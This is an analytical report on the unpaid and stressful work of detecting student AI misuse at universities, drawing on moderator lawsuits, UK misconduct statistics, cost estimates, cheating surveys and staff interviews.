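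Meta argued that it had no base in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. In June 2023 employment court judge Byram Ongaya held in an interim ruling that Meta was their "true employer," partly because they reviewed posts with Facebook's own software. Ongaya also ordered Meta to provide medical and psychological care. Settlement talks failed that October, and DW reported that the moderators had rejected an offer as too low. In December another judge found that Meta was not in contempt over wages the moderators said they were owed. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that both cases could go to trial.

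The court postponed its rulings again in February 2026, and the moderators protested, as Capital News reported in *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). In April it ruled in favor of 187 former moderators, according to an allAfrica report on Ground News. The same month, Sama announced 1,108 layoffs after Meta ended another large contract with it, according to an Associated Press story carried by WHIO. Sama had already switched from moderation to labeling AI training data. In November it told its creditors that it was liquidating, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*.

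Sama's collapse makes the "true employer" question much more important, since moderators may recover little from a contractor that no longer exists. The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, has called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. It argues that the present model leaves workers seeking redress from the contractor while the company that benefits stays out of reach (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

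The Canadian firm Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 after its moderation contract with Meta ended. More than half of them had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin. The main unions agreed to the layoffs, but a smaller one asked a court in September 2026 to cancel them, alleging that they were retaliation, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). A platform that uses contractors can end hundreds of jobs by ending one contract, whatever the court decides about motive.

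### How far the comparison with AI misuse holds

The table compares moderators with the lecturers and teaching assistants who police AI misuse. The entries describe typical arrangements.

| | Volunteer moderators | Paid moderators | Lecturers and assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to harm | Insults from users, some disturbing posts | Violent and sexual material, sometimes for hours a day | Conflict with students, seldom disturbing material |
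| Evidence | Usually on the screen | Usually on the screen | Mostly in how the student made the work, which nobody else saw |
| Relationship with the accused | Fellow member, often under a pseudonym | None | Continues for the rest of the course |
| Pay | None | Low, often through a contractor | A salary for most lecturers, limited paid hours for many assistants |
| Bargaining power | Can quit or close a community | Weak, since the company can change contractors | Unions in many places, secure jobs for some |
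| Who profits from volume | The platform | The platform | AI companies and, through large classes, sometimes the university |

The comparison fails most clearly in the first row. A lecturer may lose an evening and some sleep over a suspicious essay, but checking references doesn't cause post-traumatic stress. Lecturers also have a profession, colleagues and usually sick pay, and they can often change the assignment that caused the trouble. It would be wrong to judge what they go through by the injuries of moderators in Nairobi.

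Doubt makes the lecturer's work hard. A moderator watching a video of a killing can usually see everything needed to apply the rule. Alipour and colleagues studied the minority of cases that are less clear, using 4.3 million log entries from 24 Reddit communities, all from before ChatGPT's release. In about one case in seven, moderators had reversed one another or an automated tool. These disputes often arose where a user's intent was hard to read, as in trolling, while spam and formatting errors caused relatively few. The communities were mostly political and had chosen to publish their logs, so the share of disputed cases may be lower elsewhere.

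Suspected AI misuse looks a lot like trolling in that the same words may be innocent or not depending on facts outside the text, and lecturers normally face this ambiguity. Reddit's moderators can also correct each other, whereas a lecturer seldom has a colleague who has read the same essay. When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the second moderator had on average 51 more days of experience.

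Alipour and colleagues looked at disputed cases in the logs in which an automated tool acted first and a human made the final decision. In 93 percent of them, the tool had removed a comment and a person had then restored it. That figure covers only cases where the tool and the person disagreed, so it is not the tool's error rate. People could correct these removals easily because they could read the comment and see that it was harmless. A lecturer who rereads a flagged essay usually can't tell from the text whether the flag was wrong.

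A paid moderator never meets the person whose post comes down, but a lecturer may have to teach an accused student for another ten weeks, which makes a mistaken accusation worse for both of them. The relationship also helps the lecturer judge the case, because they can ask how the student wrote the essay and may know the student's earlier work. Volunteer moderators share a community with the people they punish and may have to put up with their anger, but they usually know them only by a username.

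Some frontline workers resemble moderators in pay much more than lecturers do. Journal reviewers, like AOL's community leaders, do unpaid work that a business depends on. A teaching assistant with a fixed number of paid hours is better off than a contractor in Nairobi, but has a similar problem if the workload grows without an increase in paid hours.

Much of the moderators' anger is about money. More posts bring in more advertising, and moderators keep the site pleasant enough for advertisers and users to stay. Li and colleagues could therefore compare the moderators' hours with Reddit's revenue, and they suggested that governments might tax companies according to how much they depend on volunteers. The same comparison can't be made for a university, which earns nothing extra when a student hands in a generated essay. The AI company may earn a subscription fee, but it does not employ the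 lecturer and has no duty to pay for the checking. Publishers that charge authors for each published article are more like platforms, because a surge in manuscripts can raise their income as well as their reviewers' workload.

The blackout of 2015 worked because moderators controlled something the company would miss at once. Lecturers who stopped checking for AI misuse would have no such leverage, because classes would still meet, grades would still go out on time, and the university might not notice for years. Overworked lecturers are therefore more likely to let cases go than to force a negotiation, as overworked moderators have sometimes done.

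## University case records and what each case costs

Universities keep files on students they formally accuse, but they don't log the hours lecturers spend on suspicious essays the way Reddit logs every action its moderators take. In the United Kingdom, freedom of information law requires universities to release recorded information on request, so journalists have collected case totals from many of them. These totals mostly leave out suspicions that a lecturer dropped or settled privately.

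### Proven cases

The Guardian made the widest count, asking 155 universities for figures and receiving replies from 131. According to NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* (2025), universities confirmed nearly 7,000 cases of cheating with AI in the 2023-24 academic year, or 5.1 for every 1,000 students. The rate the year before was 1.6. DESIblitz, a British online magazine, reported that early figures for 2024-25 pointed to about 7.5.

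Plagiarism cases fell from 19 per 1,000 students as AI spread, according to Greenberg, who covered the investigation for the technology news site DIGIT. Some students who would once have copied from a website may now generate the text instead. If so, proven misconduct could fall while cheating stays the same or grows, because universities can usually prove copying but usually can't prove that a student used AI.

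The national rate does not show how widely figures vary between universities. Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* (2024) drew on requests to the 24 research-intensive universities in the Russell Group.

| University | Suspected cases, 2022-23 | Penalties | Suspected cases, 2023-24 | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow | 36 | 26 | 130 | 78, with some cases still open |
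| Sheffield | 6 | 6 | 92 | 79 |
| Queen Mary, London | 10 | 9 | 89 | 89 |
| London School of Economics | Fewer than 5 | Not reported | 20 | Not yet available |
| Queen's, Belfast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The differences in recorded cases probably have more to do with what staff report and how the university files it than with students in Belfast being much more honest than students in Glasgow. Queen Mary penalized every student it suspected in 2023-24, which could mean that its staff judged accurately or that they reported only the clearest cases.

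The rise continued in 2024-25, when more than 2,000 Russell Group undergraduates received penalties for misusing AI, up from about 700 the year before, according to a later DESIblitz report. The Russell Group said better reporting might explain the increase.

Part of that explanation can be checked against the number of universities that keep data. In April 2025 The Boar (2025), the University of Warwick's student newspaper, found that nine of the 24 universities kept no data on AI cases. By the time of the DESIblitz report, the number was seven. If those universities are the ones missing from the totals, the average rose from about 47 penalties per university across 15 universities to about 118 across 17, so the two extra universities account for little of the increase. Better reporting within each university could still account for a lot of it, because penalties can rise when lecturers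 refer more of their suspicions to an official, even if students cheat no more than before.

### Gaps in the records

Greenberg reported that more than a quarter of the universities that answered the Guardian did not record AI misuse as a separate category in 2023-24. The University of East Anglia still did not record it separately in October 2025. The university explained in its reply to a freedom of information request, *FOI_25-271 Academic misconduct by category and policies on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that counting the AI cases would mean going back through the case files.

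The Guardian's count seems to cover universities with about half of the United Kingdom's students. Nearly 7,000 cases at a rate of 5.1 per 1,000 students implies about 1.4 million students, and the country has 2.94 million, according to official statistics quoted in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025).

Cardiff and Warwick told Times Higher Education that their departments or schools handled misconduct, and that collecting the figures centrally would be too much work. This is a natural result of leaving enforcement to departments, which can settle their own cases without a university-wide total. Michael Veale, who works on digital rights at University College London, defended the arrangement, arguing that sending everything to the center could make misconduct harder to report, because few colleagues have time to sit on panels and complex cases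 may need someone who knows the subject. Thomas Lancaster, an academic integrity specialist at Imperial College London, was more worried, and pointed out that a university with no recorded cases may still have breaches.

In 2024 Imperial was among the universities that told Times Higher Education they did not identify AI cases. It has since published a one-page table, *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI*, which lists four cases in 2023-24 and 14 in 2024-25. Panels found two of the four cases proven, and 12 of the 14. Of the 12 students, one received an informal reprimand and two received zero on the assessment with a chance to resubmit. Five received zero for the whole module, three received zero for the entire year and had to retake every assessment for a capped mark, and Imperial expelled one.

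The table's fourteen cases in a year would be a light load for a whole university, but it may leave out cases that departments dealt with from the start. Imperial sent one of the 2023-24 cases to a department for summary processing. Most of the Russell Group universities that gave The Boar figures said that departments might have pursued further cases. On average, these universities had investigated 74 students and punished 51, out of more than 20,000 undergraduates each. They punished at most 2.6 students per 1,000, about half the national rate, and missing departmental cases could explain some of the difference.

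Records can also be too coarse to answer a particular question. When Scottish Legal News asked every Scottish university that offers a law degree about suspected AI cheating, several reported a rise. Dundee at first supplied nothing because it counts cases by school, not by degree.

The newest of these counts cover 2024-25, and the information for 2026 is better on procedure than on numbers. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities and found that the procedures increasingly rely on students' declarations, admissions and vivas, with fewer safeguards than student unions might expect. A viva needs several people in a room, so this trend affects what each case costs.

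### What one case takes

The best-known estimate of the cost of a case comes from Khaleel, Harte and Borthwick Saddler of Edinburgh Napier University's business school, two of whom handle misconduct cases as academic integrity officers. *The financial impact of AI on institutions through breaches of academic integrity* examined 2,075 misconduct cases since 2019 and found that a case took an average of 56 minutes of academic time and 106 minutes of administrative time. These times cover everything from a lecturer identifying the problem and reporting it to an integrity officer, through the viva, to the paperwork afterward.

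For a university that investigates 1,000 cases a year by viva, using Scottish pay rates that include the employer's costs, they calculated:

933 academic hours × £41.42 = £38,645

1,764 administrative hours × £32.05 = £56,536

2,697 hours in total = £95,181

Each case costs about £95. At 106 minutes per case, 1,000 cases take 1,767 hours. If a full-time employee works about 1,650 hours a year, the total equals 1.6 full-time jobs. Almost two-thirds of the time is administrative, so at a university with integrity officers the lecturer does less than half of the measured work.

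The reported staff time looks low for a case that goes to a viva. Khaleel and colleagues describe a typical viva as a 30-minute meeting of an academic, an integrity officer who chairs, an administrator who takes notes, a student union representative and the student. The three university staff spend 90 minutes on it between them, which leaves 72 of the 162 minutes per case for everything else. If the integrity officer's time counted as academic, the viva alone would take 60 academic minutes, more than the 56 reported for the whole case. Either the officer's time counts as administrative, or the average includes cases that never reached a viva. If the average includes such cases, 1,000 cases with vivas would take more than 2,700 hours.

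Heriot-Watt University's cases also suggest a higher figure. The university investigated 952 cases among its online and overseas students in 2022-23. Of these, 825 needed a viva, and each viva required at least four staff. If those vivas also lasted half an hour, staff spent at least 1,650 hours in them alone.

The source of the average is also unclear. Khaleel and colleagues attribute it to the 2,075 cases, but *Let's not blame students for the shortcomings of assessment strategies of universities*, a post on the British Educational Research Association's blog, attributes the same hours to information requests to 16 Scottish universities. Neither explains whether anyone timed the work or staff estimated it later. The figure is a reasonable but imprecise guide to the size of the burden.

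### How much of the cost is due to AI

Khaleel and colleagues published their article on March 1, 2024, and presented it as a study of what AI costs universities. They supported this with steep rises in misconduct at Scottish universities, but several of the rises came before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. BERA gives figures for six universities in both 2020-21 and 2021-22, and both years had ended by then.

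| University | Misconduct cases, 2020-21 | Misconduct cases, 2021-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Stirling | 606 | 1,827 |
| Glasgow | 786 | 1,066 |
| Heriot-Watt | 1,529 | 2,545 |
| Glasgow Caledonian | 422 | 742 |
| Aberdeen | 210 | 409 |
| Strathclyde | 358 | 491 |
| Total | 3,911 | 7,080 |

Cases at the six universities rose by 81 percent in the year before ChatGPT. Stirling's figure of 1,827 is doubtful because Khaleel and colleagues give the same number as a total for two years, but the rise is still 59 percent without Stirling. At Glasgow Caledonian, cases then fell slightly, to 711, in the year ChatGPT came out. Abertay University's cases rose from 36 in 2020-21 to 184 in 2022-23, but it withheld the 2021-22 figure, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came before ChatGPT.

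Khaleel and colleagues note that other AI writing tools, including the paraphrasing program QuillBot, were available earlier, and they concede that AI may not be the whole cause. A reader, James Nicholson, commented under the article that students who had to take jobs during the cost-of-living crisis might have had less time and copied more. Since most universities did not record AI cases separately, the data can't show how much AI contributed.

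This objection weakens the claim about the total much more than the claim about each case. A viva takes the same time whatever the student used. AI probably does raise the average time per case, because a lecturer who can point to a copied source has less need of a viva.

The national estimate is much less reliable. Khaleel and colleagues put the cost to the United Kingdom at £12.4 million a year, which is what about 130 universities would spend if each held 1,000 vivas, or 130,000 in total. The Guardian found nearly 7,000 proven AI cases in 2023-24, which would cost about £665,000 at £95 each. Applying the rate of 5.1 per 1,000 to all 2.94 million students gives about 15,000 cases and £1.4 million. Including students who were investigated and then cleared would raise this somewhat, but not to £12.4 million.

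Even the £95 a case is better understood as the value of what staff would otherwise have done, such as teaching, research or going home on time, than as money the university pays out. Another reader, Jonathan Jackson, pointed out that universities lose no cash unless they hire extra staff or pay for extra hours, and that the burden falls on people as longer hours and stress. A third reader, Piotr Jaworski, added that managers don't see this burden but would see the bill for any attempt to reduce it.

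The estimate also omits the time lecturers spend on suspicions they drop. Universities may therefore spend more staff time on suspicions than on formal cases, but administrative records cannot measure that time. A drawn-out appeal like Newby's at Adelphi also costs far more than the average case.

### Estimating how many students cheat

Case counts include only students who were caught, so they can't show how common AI misuse is. To find that out, researchers have to ask students, who have good reason to lie. One solution is a list experiment, a survey that hides each person's answer. In August 2024 Newton ran one with UK undergraduates beyond their first year, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

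Newton gave 616 students six harmless statements, such as that they wore glasses or contact lenses for reading, and asked only how many were true. Another 640 students got the same six plus a seventh, that they had used AI to cheat on a university assessment in the past 12 months. Nobody could tell from a student's number whether the seventh statement was true. But in an invented example, if the first group averaged 2.50 true statements and the second 2.72, the extra 0.22 would mean that about 22 percent of the second group had used AI to cheat.

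Using the list method, Newton estimated that 21.9 percent of students had cheated. When Newton asked students in the first group directly, only 8.9 percent admitted cheating, and another 9.4 percent had used AI but did not know whether that counted as cheating. An earlier study in Vietnam found a similar gap, with 9.6 percent admitting it directly and the list method giving an estimate of 23.7 percent.

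Hiding the answers makes them more honest, but the result is less precise because the harmless answers also vary. Newton's standard error was 6.5 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 35 percent. The method can also confuse people. In a pilot, many participants answered "5" instead of "1" on a practice list where only the fifth statement was true. Newton reworded the instructions before the main survey.

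Newton also left students to decide what counted as cheating. One dyslexic student used AI to turn research notes into a first draft, then rewrote it, and called this cheating "by technicality." Another asked ChatGPT for an essay plan and did not call that cheating. Some of the 21.9 percent who said yes may have broken no rule, and some of those who said no probably had. The sample was older than the student population, with 24 percent aged 20 or under compared with 52 percent nationally.

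A much larger American study gives a lower number, finding that at least 9 percent of undergraduates had used AI to cheat. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 research-intensive public universities in spring 2024, also using indirect questions. They published the results in Science in May 2026, and Chirikov described them in an interview with Kapoor for the University of California. The share was 26 percent among daily AI users and 7 percent among monthly users. Chirikov cautioned that the survey could not show whether frequent use leads to cheating or students inclined to cheat use AI more.

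The 9 percent is a share of the students who used AI. About two-thirds of respondents used it, so the share of all students surveyed is about 6 percent (0.09 × 0.67).

Chirikov called the numbers conservative because the survey counted only students who recognized that what they were doing was not allowed. It asked whether students had submitted AI-generated content as their own work, knowing that it might not be allowed. In *Why timing matters for research into students' GenAI misuse* (2026), Chan and Brownell, two biology education researchers at Arizona State University, argue that this wording misses students who use AI to answer multiple-choice questions, which make up most of the assessment in many large biology courses. That could explain why only 5 percent of biology students reported cheating. They also consider the data obsolete as a guide to current policy, since AI models became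 much better at reasoning after the survey.

More recent surveys don't all show a surge. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports a survey of more than 6,000 students at seven UK universities. Almost a third said they did not use AI for their studies, and only 5.2 percent of habitual users admitted using it always or most of the time when they knew it was barred. Students probably underreported misuse when asked directly, as they did in Newton's survey, and the 5.2 percent excludes those who break the rule only occasionally. Meanwhile, HEPI's figure for students who put generated text straight into their work had risen to 12 percent.

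### What share universities catch

Newton's survey and the Guardian's count can be compared because they cover the same country and nearly the same period. If 219 in every 1,000 students cheated with AI in 2023-24 and universities proved 5.1 cases per 1,000, universities caught about one cheater in 43. That ratio depends heavily on which estimate of cheating is right.

| Estimate of cheating | Cheating students per 1,000 | Share caught, at 5.1 proven cases per 1,000 |
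|---|---|---|
| Newton, list experiment | 219 | 2.3 percent |
| Newton, direct question | 89 | 5.7 percent |
| Chirikov and colleagues, all US students | 60 | 8.5 percent |

The last row is only a rough check because it compares American students with British case records. American universities may catch more or fewer students, and the Science study covered only research-intensive universities. Russell Group universities are closer in type, and using their rate of at most 2.6 punished students per 1,000 would put the share caught at about 4 percent.

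The true share caught could be higher, because some of the behavior that students called cheating may have been allowed, and because a lecturer who quietly makes a student rewrite an essay has caught someone without adding to the count. It could also be lower, because the count includes some students whom universities wrongly convicted, and because the surveys count a student once a year however often the student cheats. Someone who cheated on four essays and had a 2.3 percent chance of being caught over the year ran a risk of only about 0.6 percent on each. Even with generous allowances, these figures are hard to reconcile with a system that catches even a quarter of AI misuse. We can't tell from them how many of the missing cases nobody noticed and how many a lecturer noticed and let go, for reasons that lecturers have described to interviewers.

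These shares can replace the invented 10 percent chance of a proven case in the earlier calculation of expected penalties. With a chance of 2.3 to 8.5 percent, a 100-mark penalty would mean an expected loss of 2 to 9 marks, less than the 15 marks the student in the example hoped to gain. Imperial's penalties are harsher. If losing a whole module were equivalent to losing the marks for three essays, the expected loss would be 7 to 26 marks, which would deter that student only if the higher estimates of the catch rate are right.

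However, students act on the risk they perceive, which may be much higher than the actual risk. Newton cites a 2025 HEPI survey in which 54 percent of students said fear of being accused of cheating had put them off using AI tools. That fear probably prevents some misuse, but it also discourages students from using AI in ways their university allows.

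## Interviews with lecturers and teaching assistants

Some suspicions of AI misuse never reach a university's records, so researchers have to ask the staff who had them what happened. Several have done so, mostly through long interviews with small numbers of people.

### Lecturers who keep cases to themselves

*Faculty as street-level bureaucrats* provides the most direct evidence, from a university in the United Arab Emirates given the pseudonym Rayyan University. In February 2025 an anonymous survey went to 95 lecturers and 10 university leaders who also taught, and 78 percent replied. Through the survey form, 17 people volunteered for interviews, which took place a month later. Five of the volunteers were program chairs, who manage a degree program and teach less than other staff.

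Rayyan's policy on AI is vague, but its reporting rule is clear. Staff must report a suspected violation immediately, and only an investigation committee may punish a student. Of the 17 interviewees, 15 said they did not use the official channels, although 62 percent of staff in the survey had said they followed the reporting procedure.

The two figures may be compatible, although the researcher sees a contradiction. A 78 percent response from 105 people is about 82 replies, and 38 percent of those is about 31 people, more than enough to supply the 15 interviewees who did not follow the procedure. Staff who had worked out their own ways of handling cases may have been keener to talk about them. Some people may also have believed they followed the rules because they reported the worst cases, then described the exceptions when an interviewer asked for details. The interview figure of 15 out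 of 17 is therefore probably too high for the university as a whole. Even by the survey's figure, more than a third of staff did not follow a rule that allows no exceptions.

Ten of the 17 interviewees said they kept cases out of official channels because they could not prove them. One lecturer felt the university wanted more proof than a court would. This problem is older than generative AI. The study cites Coalter, Lim and Wanorie (2007), who found that 90 percent of staff who had not reported a case cited a lack of proof, and Harper and colleagues (2019), who found that a quarter of non-reporters cited the workload. AI has added to both difficulties. In the Rayyan survey, 63 percent said it had increased their workload, and only 28 percent thought the university's AI policy was effective.

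Severe penalties also discourage lecturers from reporting students. One lecturer said that students felt like sons, and was certain that the university would dismiss any student who was reported. That belief, true or not, was enough to prevent a report. Some lecturers will respond to a doubled penalty by reporting fewer cases, which is another reason it may not deter students more.

### What they do instead

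The Rayyan lecturers had not given up on enforcing the rules. Many had replaced the official procedure with one of their own:

- One insisted on seeing a first draft of every essay and told students not to submit it if it did not look like their own work. Another also dealt with problems at the draft stage, because a student who had not yet submitted anything had not broken a rule.
- One told a student directly, "you are on my radar now," and made no report.
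- Five let students resubmit work after they had detected AI use. One of them would first ask the student to explain how they had produced the text, and found that students usually admitted it.
- At least four lowered the grade themselves. One gave a zero when the evidence was strong and a smaller reduction when it was weaker.
- Some changed the assessment. One moved all electronic submissions into the classroom, and another said that colleagues chose presentations because slides are harder to check for AI than essays.

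These methods treat students very differently. A student whose lecturer asks for a second attempt gets off more lightly than the policy intends. A student whose lecturer quietly lowers the grade gets no hearing or appeal and may not know why the grade is low. Reducing the grade in proportion to the evidence is also questionable, because it partly punishes students who may be innocent. And since the central office doesn't learn of these cases, a student can be treated as a first-time offender in every course.

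The program chairs criticized this freedom, but lecturers defended it as the only way to take account of a student's circumstances. One chair wanted every essay with a score above 20 percent flagged. Another complained that committees interpreted the same events differently. But the chairs' own practice seems to have been mixed. If only two of the 17 interviewees used the official channels, then at least three of the five chairs did not. One chair said that lecturers could settle the grade without a committee when a score exceeded 30 percent.

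A fixed threshold makes more sense for copying, where a lecturer can check the score against the matching passages. An AI score of 20 percent is an estimate that nobody can check in this way. The researcher concludes that universities should accept lecturers' discretion and put more effort into prevention. The interviews only partly support accepting discretion. They show that it is common and that lecturers have reasons for it, but nobody interviewed the students or tested whether the lecturers' suspicions were right.

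### Inside a misconduct panel

If lecturers reported every case, other academics would have to hear them. For *The procedures of investigating academic misconduct*, Nowak (2026) interviewed ten members of misconduct panels at the University of York, a Russell Group university. ChatGPT came out during the interviews, which ran from late 2022 to early 2023. Only the last four interviewees discussed it, so the study is mainly about copied and purchased essays.

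At York, three academics judge each case on the balance of probabilities. Panel members get official hours for the work, which most of the lecturers in these studies do not. Even so, several members had started without proper training, and one called their first experience of the job "totally baffling." The same member had the impression that departments often gave the role to junior staff, and some members thought it counted for little in promotion.

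Cases also arrive in bursts after each marking period. One member received 10 to 13 at once, and two people separately described their work as "firefighting." One admitted to spending less time on cases than they deserved, and another worried about making snap judgments. An average time per case does not show these peaks, when the risk of a careless decision is probably highest.

Panel members relied heavily on Turnitin's text-matching reports, even though all agreed that a report proved nothing by itself. They received the reports as PDFs and could not click through to the matching sources, so one searched Google instead. Without a report, one said, the panel had "pretty much nothing." Another said colleagues were very reluctant to act on an analysis of writing style, even when they suspected a student had bought the essay.

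This helps explain why lecturers in the Emirates and elsewhere think they cannot prove a case. York's written standard required only that misconduct was more likely than not, but in practice its panels wanted tangible evidence. An essay written by AI usually provides less of that than a copied one. A lecturer who has seen a panel reject a well-founded suspicion may reasonably decide not to refer another.

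The panels were also inconsistent. Members disagreed about how much matching text was too much, and settled their differences informally by email or in notes on the file. One member thought many cases of poor paraphrasing should have received a low mark and gone no further. The same member pointed out that a student could be investigated while friends who had used the same quotations were not, because someone else had marked the friends' work, and suggested that the central misconduct team sift the cases first.

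### What reporting feels like

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild used the term "emotional labor" for managing one's feelings to show the ones an employer expects. Her example was flight attendants, who have to stay pleasant with rude passengers. Robinson and Openo (2021), in *The Emotional Labour of Academic Integrity*, applied the idea to staff who report cheating at Medicine Hat College, a small school in Alberta, Canada.

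The college introduced a reporting form in fall 2018. Staff filed 106 reports in the first academic year, and 89 of them led to a zero on the assignment. Robinson and Openo later interviewed five instructors who had filed reports, three of whom were program coordinators. The cases predated ChatGPT and were mostly plagiarism.

The instructors welcomed the form because it let them tell students that the report was policy, not a personal attack. Dealing with students after a report was much harder. Some students stopped looking at them in the hallway. Others returned repeatedly to ask for a lighter penalty, including one who had already lost an appeal. Groups of students came to one instructor's office, and a colleague did not want her to be alone with them. International students who failed could face deportation, and one coordinator said some had been put on suicide watch. He had asked part-time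 instructors to report cases and felt responsible for what they went through afterward.

The instructors also rarely learned what the college did with their reports, partly because of privacy law. One expected the same students to cheat several more times and still graduate. Reporting also brought several instructors closer to their deans and colleagues, and some of the students they reported stayed in the program and did well. Robinson and Openo had sat on the committee that created the form, and they say openly that they wanted more staff to report. That makes their account of the downsides more believable, because it weakens the case for reporting.

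Suspected AI use makes these conversations more difficult because the lecturer has no source to show the student. For *The Affective Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Instructors of First-Year Writing*, Paxton, Kang and Yim (2026) interviewed eight instructors at four colleges and universities in Ontario between January and June 2024. Two said they were now "marking twice," once for quality and once to work out who had written the essay. Another said that essays that seemed partly AI-generated took time to mark fairly because she wanted to credit only the student's share. She was also ashamed of having missed an AI-written text.

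Paxton and colleagues describe the instructors' distress as moral injury. They take the term from Litz and colleagues (2009), who studied war veterans and defined it as the result of committing, witnessing or failing to prevent acts that violate one's deepest moral beliefs. The acts in Ontario were giving marks to AI-generated work, watching students miss the chance to learn to write, and pursuing international students whose insecurity about their English made them easy customers for AI companies. One instructor blamed OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT without considering what it would do to education.

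The label may be too strong. The researchers chose it, the instructors spoke of feeling sad, defeated and frustrated, and nobody measured their symptoms. But it does reflect that instructors felt complicit, which a count of hours would miss. An instructor with twice as much time for marking would still have to grade essays without knowing who wrote them.

A larger study suggests that this distress is spread unevenly. For *I'm Not Worried about Robots Taking Over the World*, Seeley and Cournoyea (2025) interviewed 37 academics from fields including writing, communication, chemistry and computer science at the University of Toronto Mississauga in October 2023 and January 2024. They counted 61 expressions of emotion about AI, 39 negative and 22 positive. Fear was the most common negative emotion, but it was mostly about the future of the humanities, or about society and the environment, and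 only one of the 39 negative expressions was of suspicion.

Complaints about policing came mainly from people who marked a lot of writing. A humanities lecturer who graded well over a hundred assignments a month wanted to be paid for the extra work. Another humanities academic worried that staff would focus on catching AI use and lose sight of what students had learned. Several scientists felt safe because AI could not yet do their students' assignments, but that reassurance has not lasted. Many interviewees had also seen little student work, because the interviews took place early in the term.

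### Hourly-paid staff and teaching assistants

All eight Ontario instructors were on temporary contracts, and six were sessional staff, whom universities hire course by course. One, whom the researchers call Filomena, was paid for three hours a week per course, one for meeting students and two for marking and planning. With suspected cases to discuss, the meetings alone took about six hours a week.

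Temporary staff also had more to lose from a dispute. Several feared that an accused student would complain or write a bad evaluation, and one pointed out that a tenured professor would have much more protection. Temporary staff had little say in the rules either. One instructor's colleagues had two seats on a generative AI task force, but its organizers forgot to send them the link to a meeting.

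There is very little direct evidence about teaching assistants. None of the studies described so far included an interview with an assistant who marked essays for someone else's course. One social scientist in the Toronto study mentioned that assistants were worried about heavier workloads and more cheating, but this is a second-hand account.

In *AI and Graduate Teaching Labor*, Dey (2025) interviewed five graduate teaching assistants in the English department of a public university in the American Midwest. They described extra unpaid work, including testing AI tools, redesigning assignments and monitoring how students used AI. One said that teaching students to use ChatGPT had never been in the contract. Another said that assistants worked things out first, "and then maybe it becomes policy later," which suggests that assistants can end up enforcing rules they made themselves.

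These assistants taught writing courses, so their position was closer to a lecturer's than to that of someone who only marks. The interviews were mainly about using AI in teaching. They support the view that assistants do unpaid work and have little influence over policy, but contain hardly anything about accusing students or gathering evidence. Dey, also a graduate assistant, shared many of the interviewees' complaints from the start.

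Pay disputes give a better idea of how much time assistants have for checking. At SOAS University of London, they date back to 2010. In *Resisting the temptations of AI may be impossible for underpaid markers* (2025), Buehler, a politics academic there, describes a 2014 staff survey in which part-time teachers said that more than half of their working hours were in effect unpaid. A 2016 survey put the share at 40 percent. *The Fight for Fair Pay in Universities* (Hayns, 2017) reports that, after threatening a boycott, campaigners announced in May 2017 that management had agreed to pay for time spent marking. But the disputes returned, and assistants again refused to mark in 2024-25.

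The university defended its pay during one of the earlier disputes. According to Times Higher Education's *Junior academics at Soas refuse to mark assignments*, it said that it multiplied teaching hours by 2.5 to cover administration, preparation and marking, that the union had agreed to this in 2010, and that the rate was at least as good as elsewhere. Under a formula like this, an assistant earns the same amount whether they suspect AI misuse in twenty essays or in none.

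In *Proposals to address issues with GTA/TF pay and working conditions at SOAS*, written during the 2024-25 academic year, tutors said that they did the bulk of the marking although their contracts did not mention it, and that some had well over 100 pieces to mark in a term. In an informal survey with just over 30 replies, more than 80 percent said that the paid time did not reflect how long marking took, and nobody said that it did. People with a grievance were more likely to answer, but the allowance is easier to check. *SOAS Tutors Paid 40% Less Than UCL* (Hamerow, 2025) reports that it was 24 minutes for an essay of 1,500 to 4,000 words, while the tutors calculated that two other London universities paid for an hour. SOAS replied that the scheme gave doctoral students valuable experience, and it promised more training, including in marking.

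By April 2025 SOAS was proposing 28.8 minutes. Dillon Maxwell, a union officer quoted by Buehler, worked out what that allowed for a 3,000-word essay:

28.8 minutes − 13 minutes to read it once − 5 minutes to type 200 words of feedback = 10.8 minutes

The marker has those 10.8 minutes to judge the work, apply the criteria and decide what to write. In the earlier example of effort asymmetry, looking up ten references took 30 minutes, longer than the whole allowance.

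Buehler timed the marking of one 3,000-word exam at 37 minutes. An assistant at SOAS typically marks about 300 exams, which at that speed would mean 41 hours of unpaid work (8.2 unpaid minutes × 300). Spending half an hour on each of 30 doubtful scripts would add another 15 unpaid hours. After three meetings with management, the tutors wrote on a fundraising page, *SOAS tutors fighting against casualisation*, that they had won paid inductions but no firm commitment on the marking rate.

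Marking time is short outside SOAS too. Farrago (2020), an Australian student magazine, quoted a tutor who said that colleagues often marked ten essays in one paid hour, or six minutes each. Someone working at that speed would be unlikely to notice AI use.

None of these disputes is about AI misuse, so they show that checking would usually be unpaid, but not how much of it assistants do. Buehler thinks underpaid assistants will be tempted to let AI do the marking, which most universities forbid. GPT-o3 wrote detailed comments on the same exam in 8.5 seconds. Buehler is sure that many assistants already use AI to mark, but gives no evidence of how many. If so, universities are relying on some of these assistants to police students' use of AI while giving them a strong financial reason to break the ban on AI marking.

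In a large course, an assistant may therefore see more student writing than anyone else and have the least power to act on it. Under most of the written rules, an assistant who notices a problem discusses it with the lecturer, who may drop the matter. The assistant has then spent unpaid time on it without result. Marking the essay as it stands is quicker and carries little risk. No one knows how often assistants do this, because researchers have not asked them.

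### Who agreed to talk

| Study | Interviewees | Time of interviews | How they came to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Faculty as street-level bureaucrats* | 17 staff at one university in the Emirates | About March 2025 | Volunteered after a survey |
| Nowak | 10 panel members at York | Late 2022 to early 2023 | A fellow panel member approached them |
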